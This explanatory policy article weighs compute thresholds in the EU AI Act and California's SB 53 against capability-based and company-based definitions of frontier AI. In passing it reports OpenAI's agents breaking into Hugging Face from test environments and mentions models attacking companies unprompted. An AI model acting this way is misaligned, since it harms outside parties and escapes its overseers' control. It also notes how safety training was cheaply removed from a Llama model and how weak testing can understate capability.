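The Commission could change the number without a new Act. Article 51(3) provides that it "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a duty. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) suggests that the Commission might adjust the number, add further thresholds, or both. But Article 51 doesn't specify how much the technology has to change before an amendment becomes necessary, and it sets no date for a review.

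By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The department can only advise, so the Legislature would have to make any change.

The Commission revised a related figure before publishing its guidelines. It uses 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a test that comes before the one for systemic risk. During the consultation it had proposed a different figure, based partly on small research models from universities and nonprofits, but it changed the number after deciding that these models were unrepresentative. Such a figure can therefore depend heavily on which models officials choose as examples.

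### Should the number go up or down?

Maldonado argues that the current definitions have no strong technical basis. The US government first used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. The category was meant for a handful of models, but Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

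Developers now need less compute to reach a given level of ability, as Meta claims for Muse Spark. Distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models also do much of their computing while answering questions, and a count of training operations leaves out that computing.

These trends call for opposite changes to a law's compute threshold. In a hypothetical example, a model needs 10²⁶ training operations in 2024 to become good enough to help someone build a weapon. By 2028, better methods have cut this to 10²⁵, while the leading companies use 10²⁷ to train their best models. A law meant to cover every model with the dangerous ability should lower its threshold to 10²⁵, while a law meant to cover only the most advanced models should raise it to about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher.

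Article 51 lists both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the EU's compute threshold, but lawmakers didn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Their definition supports raising the threshold because it refers to the most advanced models. Maldonado wants a definition that identifies both the technological frontier and the greatest risks, but in the example no single threshold identifies both.

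She proposes that Congress ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the purpose of these laws better than one based on a count of operations. But the government would then face the same problems companies already do, such as deciding how hard testers should try and what to do when the results are unclear.

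### Legal certainty against accuracy

With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether the law will apply, so it can budget for the duties and a regulator can prepare for the model. The threshold is also harder to evade than a capability test. A developer could make its model seem less capable by putting little effort into testing it, but would have to falsify its records to hide a large training run.

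A rule that gives companies certainty can be very inaccurate, as the EU's treatment of modified models shows. When a company modifies another company's model, the Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the second company would have to use more than 10²⁵. The researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama model for less than $200 used far less than a third of its original compute, though such a change can greatly increase the danger. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still act, but a company that relied on it would assume that it had no new duties.

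The EU's general approach is still better than California's because it treats the numerical threshold as a starting point. Developers can contest the classification of a weak model above it, and the Commission can designate a strong one below it. This makes the outcome less predictable, but mainly for unusual models. The Commission could improve the scheme by setting a review date, as US law does for dangerous pathogens, and by adding a fixed description of dangerous abilities so that a model wouldn't leave the class merely because it was old.

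### Regulating the company or the use

Some of these difficulties come from classifying models at all, so a law could regulate companies instead. The states already do this in part through their revenue test. A company is easier to identify than a model, which developers may retrain, merge and distil many times. Company-wide duties can also cover security, staff access and experiments that never become products. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside the company's own test environments, where rules that begin at release would not have applied. Stelling and colleagues note that California's frameworks must cover internal use.

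Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a leading model and still avoid California's strictest rules. Spending on AI research would be a better test for such a company, but it would still miss a small team that modifies someone else's published weights. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Supporters of the revenue test can reply that heavy paperwork would hurt small companies most, but that is a reason to simplify those companies' duties rather than ignore a dangerous model.

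Lawmakers could also regulate how people use AI. This suits harms such as discrimination, where the risk depends on whether an employer is using a model to choose staff or a student is using it to revise for an exam. Maldonado points to state laws on automated decisions and civil rights that already work this way. She wants to keep them separate from the laws on frontier models, because the frontier category could otherwise become a catch-all.

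Rules on use work when an identifiable organisation wants to stay within the law. A regulator can tell an electricity company which checks to make before a model controls part of the grid. It can't do the same for a criminal who hides his purpose, or for a model that attacks another company without anyone's permission. The developer may be the only one able to prevent those harms, and it has to start before anyone knows how the model will be used.
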